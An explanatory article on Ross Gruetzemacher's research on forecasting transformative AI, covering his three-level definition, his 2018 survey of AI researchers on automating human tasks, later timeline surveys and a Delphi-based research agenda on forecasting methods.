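# Ross Gruetzemacher's research on forecasting AI progress

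## Who is Ross Gruetzemacher, and what does he mean by transformative AI?

Ross Gruetzemacher is an associate professor of business analytics at Wichita State University in Kansas. He studies how to forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI), especially the arrival of transformative AI, meaning systems whose effects on society would be very large whether or not they think as people do. His curriculum vitae lists two engineering degrees from the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga, the second with a thesis that simulated how particles travel through the human airway, followed by a year as a data scientist. He turned to business and information systems at Auburn University in Alabama, where he completed a doctorate in 2020. In his dissertation, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2020), he asked how best to forecast such systems and tried a survey, interviews, an analysis of publication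 data and several scenario techniques. He traveled to more than 25 AI conferences in 12 countries for the project.

After a year at the University of Memphis, he joined Wichita State in August 2021. Wichita State University's *Wichita State celebrates faculty at Tenure and Promotion Awards* lists him among the associate professors who received tenure in April 2026. He is also executive director of the Transformative Futures Institute and a research affiliate of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, according to CSER's *Ross Gruetzemacher*, a biography that predates his promotion. Some of his work at Wichita State concerns AI already in use. In 2022, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation gave him $45,907 to review AI tools for researchers, according to WSU Foundation's *WSU professor receives Alfred P. Sloan Foundation grant for AI research*. Wichita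 State University's *Barton School Launches Barton Foresight* (2025) names him as a contributor to the first issue of *AI Outlook*, the business school's publication on AI for businesses and universities.

His research uses both statistical forecasting, which fits a trend to past values of some quantity and extends it, and judgmental forecasting, which gathers people's estimates through surveys, interviews or group exercises. Gruetzemacher concluded in his dissertation that something as complex as transformative AI calls for both, together with scenarios. Any forecast needs a forecasting target, an event or value stated so exactly that people can later agree on whether it came about. "AI will understand language" is too vague, but "A program will beat the human score of 89.8 on SuperGLUE by the end of 2020" is exact enough. SuperGLUE is a set of language-comprehension tests for software.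 The best score on it at any given date is an indicator, a measurable quantity whose trend may help forecasters judge progress.

The early history of SuperGLUE shows how the two kinds of forecast can differ. Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2021), in *Deep Transfer Learning & Beyond*, recount that the first entry, Google's model BERT, scored 69.0. Within three months, a team at Facebook had reached 84.6. Some observers then judged that the last few points would be far harder to gain, as with self-driving cars. But the gap to the human score had shrunk by three quarters, from 20.8 points to 5.2, and anyone who assumed it would shrink by three quarters again would have forecast 88.5. Less than three months later, Google's next model, T5, scored 88.9. This is one hand-picked case with a trend based on two data points. Under the same rule, models would also have stayed just below the human score forever,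 but several soon passed it.

All of that concerns what a program can do on a test. Gruetzemacher is mainly interested in how such programs affect society, so he needed a different kind of target.

### Naming AI by its effects

The usual names for advanced AI, "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), refer to a machine with something like the range of human abilities. In *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, objected that these names imply that only a human-like or very general system could upset the way people live. As one counterexample, they point out that a well-funded authoritarian state could use AI far narrower than any human mind to watch its population, and that this could permanently change its power to suppress dissent. They add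 that whether this happens depends more on politics than on the technology.

They define transformative AI by its consequences. The core of their definition is irreversibility, meaning that a technology contributes to changes that people cannot in practice undo. Irreversibility alone is not enough, as one of their own examples shows. The QWERTY keyboard, first patented in 1878, has locked typists into an arrangement of keys that many people think inferior, but nobody would call the result a new era. The definition must also depend on how much of life the change affects and how large and sudden it is.

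*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the journal *Futures* in 2022, uses breadth and extremity to separate three levels. The AI examples in the last column below come from the paper's 2019 preprint.

| Level | Kind of change | Historical comparison | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Practically irreversible, but mostly within one domain or sector, such as warfare | Nuclear weapons | Drone swarms |
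| Transformative AI | Practically irreversible, and broad enough to reach most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Learning algorithms at work across most sectors |
| Radically transformative AI | Practically irreversible, and so broad and extreme that measures of human progress and well-being shift radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Machines that can do every job better and more cheaply than people |

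Electricity and the combustion engine belong to what economists call general purpose technologies. Nearly every part of the economy uses them, they set off further inventions, and they raise productivity widely. The two revolutions in the bottom row went further. Agriculture turned hunter-gatherers into settled civilizations, and around the time of the industrial revolution measures of health, income, energy use and political freedom all changed course together. (A role-play game about competition in AI later took over the name "radically transformative AI".)

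The preprint had only two levels, transformative and radically transformative. It used both nuclear power and electricity as models for the lower level. This pairing was awkward because Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone noted that nuclear weapons had a far less general effect than electricity or steam. The published version fixes this by giving the single-sector case its own level. It also drops the preprint's third dimension, "fundamentality", meaning how far a change affects the basic ways in which people live, work and organize.

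A smaller change in wording may matter more. In 2019, transformative AI was defined as AI that "leads to" irreversible change. The later definition is AI "with potential to lead to practically irreversible" change across the whole of society and its economy. Adding "practically" is sensible because almost any change can be undone with enough effort. Adding "potential" is harder to assess. It lets planners apply the label before any harm or benefit has occurred, which is presumably the purpose of a policy term, but it also means people can agree on every fact about a technology and still disagree about whether it qualifies.

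Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone had two reasons for including the middle level. They thought that people in AI policy were preparing for the most extreme outcome or dealing with problems already at hand, and were neglecting what lay between. They also argued from history. Steam power came before the industrial revolution and the domestication of plants before the agricultural one, so in both cases a merely transformative technology preceded the radical change and at first drove it. If AI follows the same course, the middle level would serve as a warning. They allow for a "radical shift", in which a secret research program produces radically transformative AI with no lesser upheaval beforehand, but they call it very unlikely. Two revolutions are weak evidence for that judgment. A sudden jump seems easiest to imagine with a technology that might help to design its own successor, and neither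 revolution involved one.

### One term, several thresholds

The phrase "transformative AI" was in use before 2019. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy used it for future AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". In the table's terms, this is Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's *radically* transformative AI. AI with effects on the scale of electricity's would be transformative by their definition but not by Karnofsky's.

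That difference can invalidate a comparison of forecasts. If one person expects transformative AI in 2030 and another expects it in 2050, they may hold the same view of the future but use different definitions. This problem also applies to Gruetzemacher's own work, since *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), the preprint of the 2018 survey, set the threshold by the share of economically useful work that AI could take over.

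Almost nobody could miss transformative AI as Karnofsky defines it, because a second industrial revolution would be visible throughout government statistics. His definition also keeps attention on the outcomes with the highest stakes. But it doesn't help a government facing a change the size of electricity, which could ruin a pension system or reshape a labor market. The three levels therefore seem more useful for planning. Karnofsky's definition is easier to use for a forecasting question that must eventually be settled, although a judge would still have to decide what "comparable to" means.

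### Language models as a test case

Language models are the obvious technology to apply the levels to, partly because Gruetzemacher wrote about them before most people outside the field had heard of them. His review with David Paradice, a professor at Auburn, covers models that use the transformer, a neural network design from 2017. Transformers handle long passages better than earlier designs, and engineers can train them on enormous amounts of text. The review is for scholars of information systems, who study how organizations use computers, and much of it is practical advice on replacing older text-analysis tools.

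To see what those scholars were using, they also searched the field's three leading journals in September 2020 for work published or accepted since 2016 that relied on text mining, sentiment analysis or natural language processing. They found 55 papers. None used a transformer model, and only one cited BERT, as an idea for future work, although BERT had been out for nearly two years and was free to use. Slow publication explains part of this, since many of the 55 studies must have begun before BERT existed. The search is still a small, useful measure of how long a good tool can go unused by researchers whose job is to study such tools.

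Gruetzemacher and Paradice thought that "language user interfaces", which let people get valuable work done by instructing a computer in ordinary language, could soon become practical and widespread. They imagined systems that answer questions by drawing on an organization's entire archive, and they saw no sign that gains from larger models would level off soon. They expected AI to augment people's jobs before replacing them, and concluded that the models were likely to bring transformative change to organizations and society.

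The predicted direction was right, and the view was far from common in 2021. But most of these statements have no date or measure, so they can't be fairly scored as forecasts. Gruetzemacher came closer to giving a date in a 2022 article for the *Harvard Business Review*. According to Wichita State University's *Gruetzemacher authors article featured in Harvard Business Review*, he discussed the potential of language processing to transform many traditional roles in organizations during the current decade.

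By late 2026, language interfaces are clearly widespread. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), roughly one person in seven worldwide. But in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centers has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, but that spending would count toward GDP even if nobody ever got any use out of the buildings.

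Language models are not radically transformative, at least not yet, because neither figure shows anything like the break in living standards that came with industry. Whether they reach the middle level is contested. A billion users is good evidence of breadth, though a user count doesn't measure how much those people's lives have changed. The widespread rise in productivity that marks a general purpose technology is missing, or too faint for economists to agree on. Neither figure bears on irreversibility. Language models do not yet qualify as "transformative" under the 2019 wording, which requires that the change happen, but it is hard to deny that they qualify under the published wording, which requires only the potential for it.

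Narrowly transformative AI is the easiest level to believe in, but worldwide totals are the wrong evidence for it. A better test would be whether employers in a single trade, such as customer support, could go back to the old way of working if they wanted to.

### Can anyone apply the levels before the change is over?

There is a good case that we can't tell in advance how transformative a technology will be, because irreversibility and a lasting break in economic growth both depend on what happens later. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone acknowledge that because they define the levels by results, they can only hypothesize about which kinds of system belong at each level, and that a technology that looks mildly transformative may turn out to be much more so.

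Steam power shows how hard it is to judge the scale of a change while it is happening. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use a chronology from the scholar Robert Ayres, which dates the move from water power to coal and steam to between 1770 and 1800, while steam reaches textiles and railroads only between 1825 and 1850. An observer in 1800 could have made a decent case for calling steam "transformative" but would have had little evidence for "radically transformative". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave the question of why steam led to change on a different scale from electricity to future research. Until someone answers it, people living through such a change can't reliably tell whether it is more like steam or electricity.

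Fisher and Severini (2025) take the doubt further. They argue that disputes over whether AGI would transform society are fundamentally philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, rather than about the technologies themselves. If so, more data on language models would not resolve these disputes, because each side would interpret the data according to its own view of how technology changes the world.

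The best reply is to treat the levels as forecasts rather than verdicts. Nobody can know in 2026 whether language models have permanently changed society, but people can estimate the probability, say what evidence would change their estimate, and revise it as evidence comes in. For the middle level, that means choosing indicators in advance, such as output per hour worked. Another might be how firms respond when a supplier raises its prices sharply, since a firm that pays because it can no longer manage otherwise is showing something close to practical irreversibility. Two people with opposite philosophies of technology can still agree on figures like these, which answers much of Fisher and Severini's objection. Part of the objection remains, because the two people must first agree on which figures count.

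Early productivity data can do little to show whether language models are the next electricity or a disappointment. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, whom Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone cite, describe a "productivity J-curve". In their account, firms that adopt a general purpose technology first spend years on retraining and reorganization, which official statistics mostly fail to count as investment, so measured productivity looks weak before it rises. The weak figures of 2026 are therefore what one would expect in either case. Someone who believes language models are transformative can always use the J-curve to explain weak figures, so such figures could never prove that person wrong.

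A deadline would fix that, and the published paper nearly gives one. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone considered it plausible that transformative AI would arise over the following decade, or by about 2031, possibly through larger language models. That expectation has arguably come true already if the definition includes the word "potential", but if the claim is about broad and lasting economic change, it has about five more years to come true.

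## When did AI researchers in 2018 expect machines to be able to do most human work?

In the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and their Auburn colleague Kang Bok Lee asked people at three AI conferences when machines would be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do. The median respondent saw an even chance of this by 2028, 2043 and 2068, respectively. These forecasts are easier to check than a prediction that AI will transform society, because they attach a date to a share of work.

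Two of the conferences, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), met one after the other in Stockholm in July and drew mainstream AI researchers. The third was the Joint Multi-Conference on Human-Level Artificial Intelligence (HLAI), held in Prague in August, which included the annual conference on artificial general intelligence. The team approached attendees at random, emailed a survey link to those who agreed to take part, and sent up to two reminders. They collected 406 addresses and received 203 responses, of which 164 were complete. There were 119 complete responses from 286 addresses in Stockholm (42%) and 45 from 120 in Prague (38%). The preprint gives different completion rates for the two cities, but they don't match its own counts.

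### From three answers to a probability curve

In this study, Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted AI as transformative if it replaced people in at least 50% of economically useful work. They left the terms "transformative AI" and "AGI" out of the questionnaire and asked instead about "human tasks", meaning all the distinct tasks that people currently do for pay. A job consists of many such tasks, so AI might do half of what a lawyer does without replacing any lawyer.

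The questions don't quite match the definition, because half of all distinct tasks could be far more or far less than half of all work. Millions of people drive vehicles, for example, but very few restore paintings.

Respondents estimated when two kinds of AI would perform tasks at or above the level of a typical human. A narrow system does one task or class of tasks, and the narrow scenarios concern what many such systems could do collectively. A broadly capable system is a single algorithm that can do a wide variety of tasks.

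For each scenario, respondents estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, for example 10, 25 and 60 years. The team then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers. Gamma curves start at zero and can have a long tail, which suits an event that may be very far off. They have only two adjustable numbers, so they usually can't match all three answers exactly, and the team chose the curve with the smallest squared errors. To combine the respondents' forecasts, the team took the median of the individual curves.

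The table shows the median answers before any curve fitting, in years from 2018.

| Scenario | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Year of the 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow systems can do 50% of human tasks | 5 | 10 | 28.5 | 2028 |
| Narrow systems can do 90% | 10 | 25 | 50 | 2043 |
| A broadly capable system can do 90% | 15 | 32.5 | 60 | 2050 or 2051 |
| Narrow systems can do 99% | 25 | 50 | 99 | 2068 |
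| A broadly capable system can do 99% | 30 | 50 | 100 | 2068 |

The combined curves give nearly the same 50% dates, except that the last is about 56 years away instead of 50. The typical respondent therefore saw an even chance of transformative AI, as the team defined it, by 2028.

Fifteen people gave at least one date more than 5,000 years away, and all 15 did so for both 99% scenarios. The team took such answers to mean "never" and left them out of the calculations, so the 2068 dates are probably a little early as a summary of everyone's views.

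In a separate question, respondents estimated what share of human tasks AI could feasibly do at fixed dates. The median answers were 21.5% in 2018, 40% in 2023 and 60% in 2028. Individual answers covered the whole possible range, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought they were of little use for quantitative forecasting. The medians also don't quite match the table. If the share rises steadily between 2023 and 2028, it passes 50% in about 2026, two years before the date the same people gave when asked about 50% directly.

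The wording of a question can change forecasts by decades. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, researchers estimated a 50% chance that machines would surpass people at every task within 45 years. When the question was about all jobs, the estimate was 120 years, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues considered the two questions logically equivalent.

*Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2020) reports the same survey, conducted at three AI conferences in 2018, so it adds no independent evidence for the dates. Its medians match the preprint's, with 21.5% rounded to 22%, with one exception. Its abstract gives a median of 15 years for a 10% chance of automating 99% of tasks, while the preprint gives 25 years for narrow systems and 30 for a broadly capable one. In the preprint, 15 years is the median for a broadly capable system automating 90% of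 tasks, so someone may have mixed up the 90% and 99% scenarios.

### People at the human-level AI conference expected it sooner

The clearest statistical result concerns which conference people attended. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used a regression to estimate how forecasts varied with conference, occupation, region and gender, holding the other three fixed. They jointly modeled the logarithm of each person's 50% date and the logarithm of the gap between the 10% and 90% dates, which measures uncertainty. They excluded the seven of the 164 respondents who worked in fields such as sales or journalism.

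For a broadly capable system that can do 99% of tasks, the coefficient for attending HLAI was -0.774. Because the scale is logarithmic, this means multiplying the expected number of years by *e* to the power of -0.774, or about 0.46, assuming natural logs, the default in the R software the team used. If someone in Stockholm expected such a system in 50 years, an otherwise similar person at HLAI in Prague would typically have expected it in about 23. The gap between the 10% and 90% dates shrinks by a similar factor, from 70 years to about 33.

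The effect was weaker for the nearest scenario, narrow systems that can do half of all tasks, where the multiplier was about 0.69 and the result was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.061). Gruetzemacher and colleagues write in the journal article that the groups had similar expectations for the current decade but differed on the extreme scenarios. HLAI attendees gave a median of 15 years for a 50% chance of automating 90% of tasks, compared with 25 years for the whole sample.

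HLAI attendees may have known more about general systems, or they may have entered the field because they already believed such systems were near. The survey data don't show which explanation is right. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had found the same pattern in 2012, when the groups from AGI conferences gave the earliest dates in their survey. HLAI attendees supplied 27% of the complete responses, and a larger share would have made the headline dates earlier. But conference, occupation, region and gender together explained only about 6% to 16% of the variation in the 50% dates, so most of the disagreement remained after accounting for these differences.

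The questionnaire included four questions about events that might happen within three years, because seeing who forecasts well over short periods could help readers decide whom to believe. Most of the answers were not yet known when the team wrote the preprint, so they tried a shortcut they called "naive calibration". They assumed that nobody without inside information should ever answer 0% or 100%, and added a variable to the regression for whether an expert had done so at least once. Of the 157 experts, 41 had.

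It made no significant difference to the 50% dates. It was linked to the width of people's ranges in the two 99% scenarios, but the preprint doesn't state which group had the wider ranges. Adding the variable seemed to help most in the 99% broadly capable scenario, where the share of variation in uncertainty explained rose from 5.6% to 11.4%. That gain is suspect because the preprint's figures from before the variable was added match those for the 99% narrow scenario to four decimal places, although the underlying coefficients differ. One set is probably a copying error. Gruetzemacher and colleagues called the test inconclusive and recommended a more careful experiment.

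The rule is also rough, because someone who answers 0% may be rounding down from half a percent. And skill at short-range forecasting may not settle a dispute about distant dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and finds that the two groups predicted the events of a single year about equally well.

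### How the forecasts have fared

Two of the four short-range questions were about self-driving cars. A "level four" car drives itself only in a limited area or set of conditions, and a "level five" car does so anywhere a person could. Whether level four cars were available by the end of 2019 depends on what counts as available. By then, Waymo had a ride service in the suburbs of Phoenix and had begun offering rides with nobody at the wheel to a few passengers. Level five cars were not available by the end of 2021.

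In Stockholm, the team also asked whether OpenAI's software would beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2. The software lost both its matches against professionals at the game's world championship in August 2018, then beat the reigning champions in April 2019. The preprint doesn't give the probabilities respondents assigned to any of these events, so readers can't check the forecasts against the outcomes.

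The respondents' forecast about computing power failed badly. They saw an OpenAI chart on which the computing power used to train milestone AI systems had doubled every 3.5 months for six years. Their combined forecast put the probability that this would continue for ten more years at more than 75%. That would mean about 34 more doublings, or a 20-billion-fold increase. Even if computation became 100 times cheaper, a training run that cost $1 million in 2018 would cost $200 trillion in 2028, more than the world produces in a year.

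The trend ended almost immediately. According to OpenAI's figures, training GPT-3 in 2020 took only about twice as much computing power as training AlphaGo Zero, the largest system on the chart, in 2017. If the trend had continued, GPT-3 would have taken more than 400 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

Presumably few respondents multiplied out the doublings. They were experts in machine learning, which doesn't require knowing what chips and electricity will cost in ten years. In the journal article, Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite the computing forecasts as a reason to think extreme labor-displacing AI plausible within the decade, but the error means the forecasts don't support that conclusion. It doesn't invalidate the dates in the table, since respondents gave them separately, but anyone who relied on the computing trend when choosing a date had a bad reason for their choice.

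There is better evidence on the share of tasks that AI can do. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took more than 6,000 text-based tasks suitable for a language model from a US Department of Labor database and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. On tasks that take a person around an hour and a half, models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend holds, the success rate will reach 88% to 97% for most text-based tasks by 2030, at a quality that is just good enough.

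That 70% is a success rate, whereas the 2018 forecast of 60% by 2028 refers to the share of human tasks AI can do, so comparing them doesn't show that AI is ahead of schedule. A model that succeeds seven times in ten at every task may not be able to do any of them dependably. Mertens and colleagues found broad improvement across tasks rather than sudden mastery of a few, which is closer to this case than to a model that always succeeds at 70% of tasks. Their sample also leaves out physical work. If text-based tasks were half of all human tasks (a figure chosen only for illustration), AI could master every one of them and still fall short of 60%. The 2028 forecast therefore looks reasonable for desk work, but whether it will hold for work as a whole is still uncertain.

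### Why an automatable task is not a lost job

Respondents estimated when it would be *feasible* for AI to do a task, not when AI would displace workers, although the journal article has "labor displacement" in its title and "90% labor displacement" in its highlights. In the preprint, Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that the study by design led to no conclusions about economic impact. The article adds the argument that if AI practitioners see a one-in-ten chance that AI will be able to do 90% of human tasks within ten years, researchers on the future of work should study what would follow, even if AI never reaches human level. That argument seems right, and it needs only the feasibility forecasts.

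Being able to automate work does not necessarily lead to job loss. An employer who automates half of a lawyer's tasks may keep the lawyer for the other half, or may give the same work to fewer lawyers. AI may cost more than the worker, and regulation may forbid its use. A forecaster quoted in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* expects AI to change the economy faster than almost anything before it, but thinks job displacement could still be surprisingly slow. The forecaster also notes that some activities that look more like leisure today may later count as work in official statistics.

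*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports a survey of academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public. The first four groups came to nearly 200 people, according to HRD's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*. Even when asked to suppose "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks, the experts expected the share of US adults in the labor force to fall only from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million lost jobs, to AI. They expected annual economic growth of around 4%, compared with 2.5% in their forecast without that assumption.

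These are only forecasts, and the experts may underestimate the effects of machines that no economy has had before. The experts in the working paper disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. Gruetzemacher's 2018 survey collected only dates for capabilities, so it did not measure the larger source of disagreement about jobs.

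### Later surveys

The dates given in 2018 were typical for the time. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports the medians of two other surveys of AI researchers from around then. The median in the 2016 survey was 2061 for AI that outperforms people at all tasks, and the median in the 2019 survey was 2060 for machines that can do almost all human tasks. Gruetzemacher's respondents gave 2068 for 99% of tasks.

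*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The researchers' median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes as 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. The forecast for full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116. As in 2016, researchers expected full automation of labor to come later than machines that outperform people at every task, this time by almost 70 years.

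Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a newer survey of AI researchers in November. More than half favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This doesn't show when they expect automation, since a person might want a slowdown because powerful systems seem close or because today's systems already seem dangerous.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which draws on a panel questioned in April and May, offers a closer comparison. It defines AGI as an affordable system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median date was 2050, almost the same as the date forecast in 2018 for a broadly capable system that can do 90% of tasks. However, the 2018 scenario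 included physical work, and the newer one sets a much higher standard for desk work.

The 2050 date also depends on the assumption that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave this a probability of 80%. Without that assumption, the date for an even chance would be somewhere in the late 2050s.

There are signs that this panel underestimates AI progress. The research organization METR measures the length of software tasks that AI models can complete with 80% success, where length is the time a human expert needs. The panel's experts expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey had closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts covering 18 months and found that AI experts had underestimated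 progress, though by less than the public or forecasters with strong records. Software is a favorable case for AI because a program can be run to see whether it works, so fast progress there may not carry over to every desk occupation. Still, the recent errors give more reason to move the panel's date earlier than to move it later.

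## Which questions and methods did his research agenda put first?

For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked experts what people who forecast AI should work on. The experts rated how to check forecasts sooner as the most important question. Without earlier checks, finding out which respondents to the 2018 survey were right would mean waiting until 2068. Among methods, the experts gave their highest score to hybrids, which combine statistics with human judgment. *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* published the agenda in September 2021 as *Forecasting AI progress* (2021), and the abstract still lists checking forecasts among the top priorities. The scores below are from the 2020 preprint.

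### From four open questions to a ranking

The team used the Delphi technique, which collects experts' judgments in rounds and shows participants a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The RAND Corporation developed it for forecasting, but researchers in medicine, art therapy and school counseling have also used it to choose research topics.

The team invited 32 people with experience in economics, technology forecasting, AI forecasting or foresight exercises such as scenario planning. Fifteen took part, five of them from universities, four from companies, four from nonprofits and two from governments. They first answered four open questions:

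1. Is forecasting AI progress a well-defined research topic, or could it be?
2. Which questions should researchers prioritize?
3. Which methods should they use?
4. Which important topics do they neglect?

Four facilitators merged duplicate answers, shortened the rest and sorted them into 39 questions and 29 methods. They put the list in a shared document and invited anonymous discussion, but received only two minor comments. Twelve of the 15 experts then scored the items from 1 to 5 for importance and for feasibility, and they could skip any item. The facilitators mistakenly left the first question on the list, about which forecasting targets matter most, off the scoring sheet.

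Each expert scored the items only once, whereas participants in a Delphi forecast can usually revise their estimates after seeing the group's. The averages therefore summarize separate opinions and don't show that the group came to agree.

| Item | Importance | Feasibility | People who rated importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Questions* | | | |
| How to validate forecasts of AI progress | 4.62 | 3.84 | 8 |
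| How to use forecasts to inform decision makers | 4.54 | 3.34 | 8 |
| Which targets matter for practical, near-term decisions | 4.48 | 3.83 | 11 |
| How effective long-term forecasting can be | 4.10 | 2.13 | 9 |
| *Methods* | | | |
| Hybrid methods | 4.52 | 3.78 | 6 |
| Identifying clear forecasting targets | 4.29 | 3.67 | 7 |
| Extrapolation | 4.07 | 4.40 | 6 |
| Prediction markets | 3.18 | 3.71 | 8 |
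| Forecasting tournaments | 2.99 | 3.93 | 8 |
| Calibration training | 2.79 | 3.98 | 7 |

Validating a forecast means finding out how much to trust it, ideally before the date it refers to. The experts' question mentions two sources of evidence, historical data and near-term progress. The preprint's main example of a historical success is a forecast in a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. They plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the human champion in 1997. However, most of the abilities people want to forecast lack a rating scale like the one in chess, which applies to both people and programs.

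The other approach is to judge people's long-range forecasts by their near-term record, which was the idea behind the 2018 survey's short-range questions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues leave open whether this works. They suggest following people with good records over five to ten years, and building a model that predicts a forecast's accuracy from its time horizon. The experts considered the effectiveness of long-term forecasting important too, but gave it the lowest feasibility score of the 38 scored questions.

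The other two leading questions are about usefulness. An accurate forecast can still be of no use to governments or companies, so Gruetzemacher and colleagues propose asking policymakers and executives which past forecasts would have helped them. They also propose breaking vague targets into measurable parts. In one suggested experiment, researchers would forecast the best SuperGLUE score on a given date from the size of the largest language model and the size of the largest cleaned set of training text.

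The low scores at the bottom of the table fit poorly with the high score at the top. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. In a forecasting tournament, organizers score contestants on accuracy. Both produce many dated, checkable forecasts, which validating AI forecasting requires. Perhaps the experts thought these methods worked badly for AI, where good questions are hard to write, or perhaps they didn't consider the two lists together. Calibration training, which teaches people to give probabilities that match how often they turn out to be right, had the lowest importance score of all 29 methods.

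Gruetzemacher and colleagues had doubts about the generally low scores for judgment. They noted that Philip Tetlock, a forecasting researcher whose books criticize expert predictions, had come to see value in expert opinion on AI. In the summary of the first round, 60% of the views on methods favored statistics, 25% favored judgment, and only about 15% favored hybrids. Five of the nine methods ranked most important were statistical, and one was judgmental.

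### Six raters are too few to pick a winner

Hybrid methods lead extrapolation by 0.45 points. Six people rated each, with standard deviations of 0.83 and 0.65, so the standard error of the gap is

√(0.83²/6 + 0.65²/6) ≈ 0.43.

The lead is therefore about one standard error. If experts in general valued the two methods equally, samples this small would still show a gap at least this large roughly three times in ten. This estimate treats the two sets of raters as separate because the preprint doesn't include individual scores, though some people probably rated both methods. The runner-up, identifying clear targets, is only 0.23 points behind.

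The order of the top questions is just as fragile. Validation leads near-term targets by 0.14 points, and its average would have dropped by 0.125 if one of its eight raters had scored it one point lower.

Comparisons between the top and bottom of the list are more reliable. Hybrids scored 1.73 points higher than calibration training, about three standard errors, although picking the two extremes from a list of 29 exaggerates the difference. It's reasonable to conclude that these experts preferred hybrids to calibration training, but not that they preferred hybrids to extrapolation.

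Missing scores add to the problem. Half of the 12 experts didn't rate the importance of hybrid methods, and people who rate an unfamiliar method may be the ones who like it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the missing scores as their first major limitation. They tried to correct for them but judged the corrections inadequate.

The preprint also has some errors in reporting its results. The table lists six people as rating the importance of hybrids, but the text says five people scored them and a footnote says two. The main text calls validation both the most important and the most feasible question, but in the table it ranks eighth for feasibility, and how to combine and report metrics ranks first, at 4.31. The text also calls literature reviews the most feasible method, at 4.43, but expert adjustment, in which experts correct a statistical forecast, scored 4.60. These errors don't undermine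 the advice that newcomers begin with a literature review, which takes few resources and still ranked near the top.

Wording affected the scores, as it had affected dates in the surveys of AI researchers. The experts gave 3.00, the joint lowest importance score for any question, to developing a broader discipline for measuring AI progress, modelled on psychometrics (the measurement of human mental abilities). They gave 4.20, the third-highest score for any method, to combining test results into metrics for comparing AI with people. Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought the two items had much the same aim and that the phrasing may have obscured this.

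All 17 people who didn't take part had published on the topic, but five of the 15 participants had not. Those five all worked on forecasting platforms, such as prediction markets. Prediction markets still scored low, with an average of 3.18, though these five might have been expected to raise the score. The eight raters also disagreed sharply. Their scores had a standard deviation of 1.59, which is possible only if at least one score was below 2 and at least one was above 4.

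Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn against dropping a topic because it scored low, since each one was proposed by at least one expert. That seems right, and the agenda is more useful as a list of projects than as a ranking.

### Gruetzemacher's own hybrid

The experts rated hybrids as a class and not any particular design. For a starting point, the preprint refers readers to a design by its own lead author. Gruetzemacher (2019), in *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI*, argued that a bare date for transformative AI is of little use, because it leaves out which technologies might lead there. (Here he defined transformative AI as any set of AI technologies with the potential to dramatically reshape social structures or people's quality of life.) He proposed a repeating cycle:

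1. Forecasters gather inputs, including trends in indicators, data mined from patents and publications, surveys and interviews. They can add prediction markets or a Delphi study.
2. They break this material into manageable pieces and question experts about them in repeated rounds of questionnaires and interviews.
3. From the answers, they draw a map of future technologies, with arrows from each technology to those it would help bring about.
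4. They estimate dates for the nearest technologies and use a computer simulation to work out dates for the more distant ones.
5. Planners use the map to write scenarios that add politics, economics and social change. Meanwhile, the forecasters use it to choose new targets and start again, perhaps once a year.

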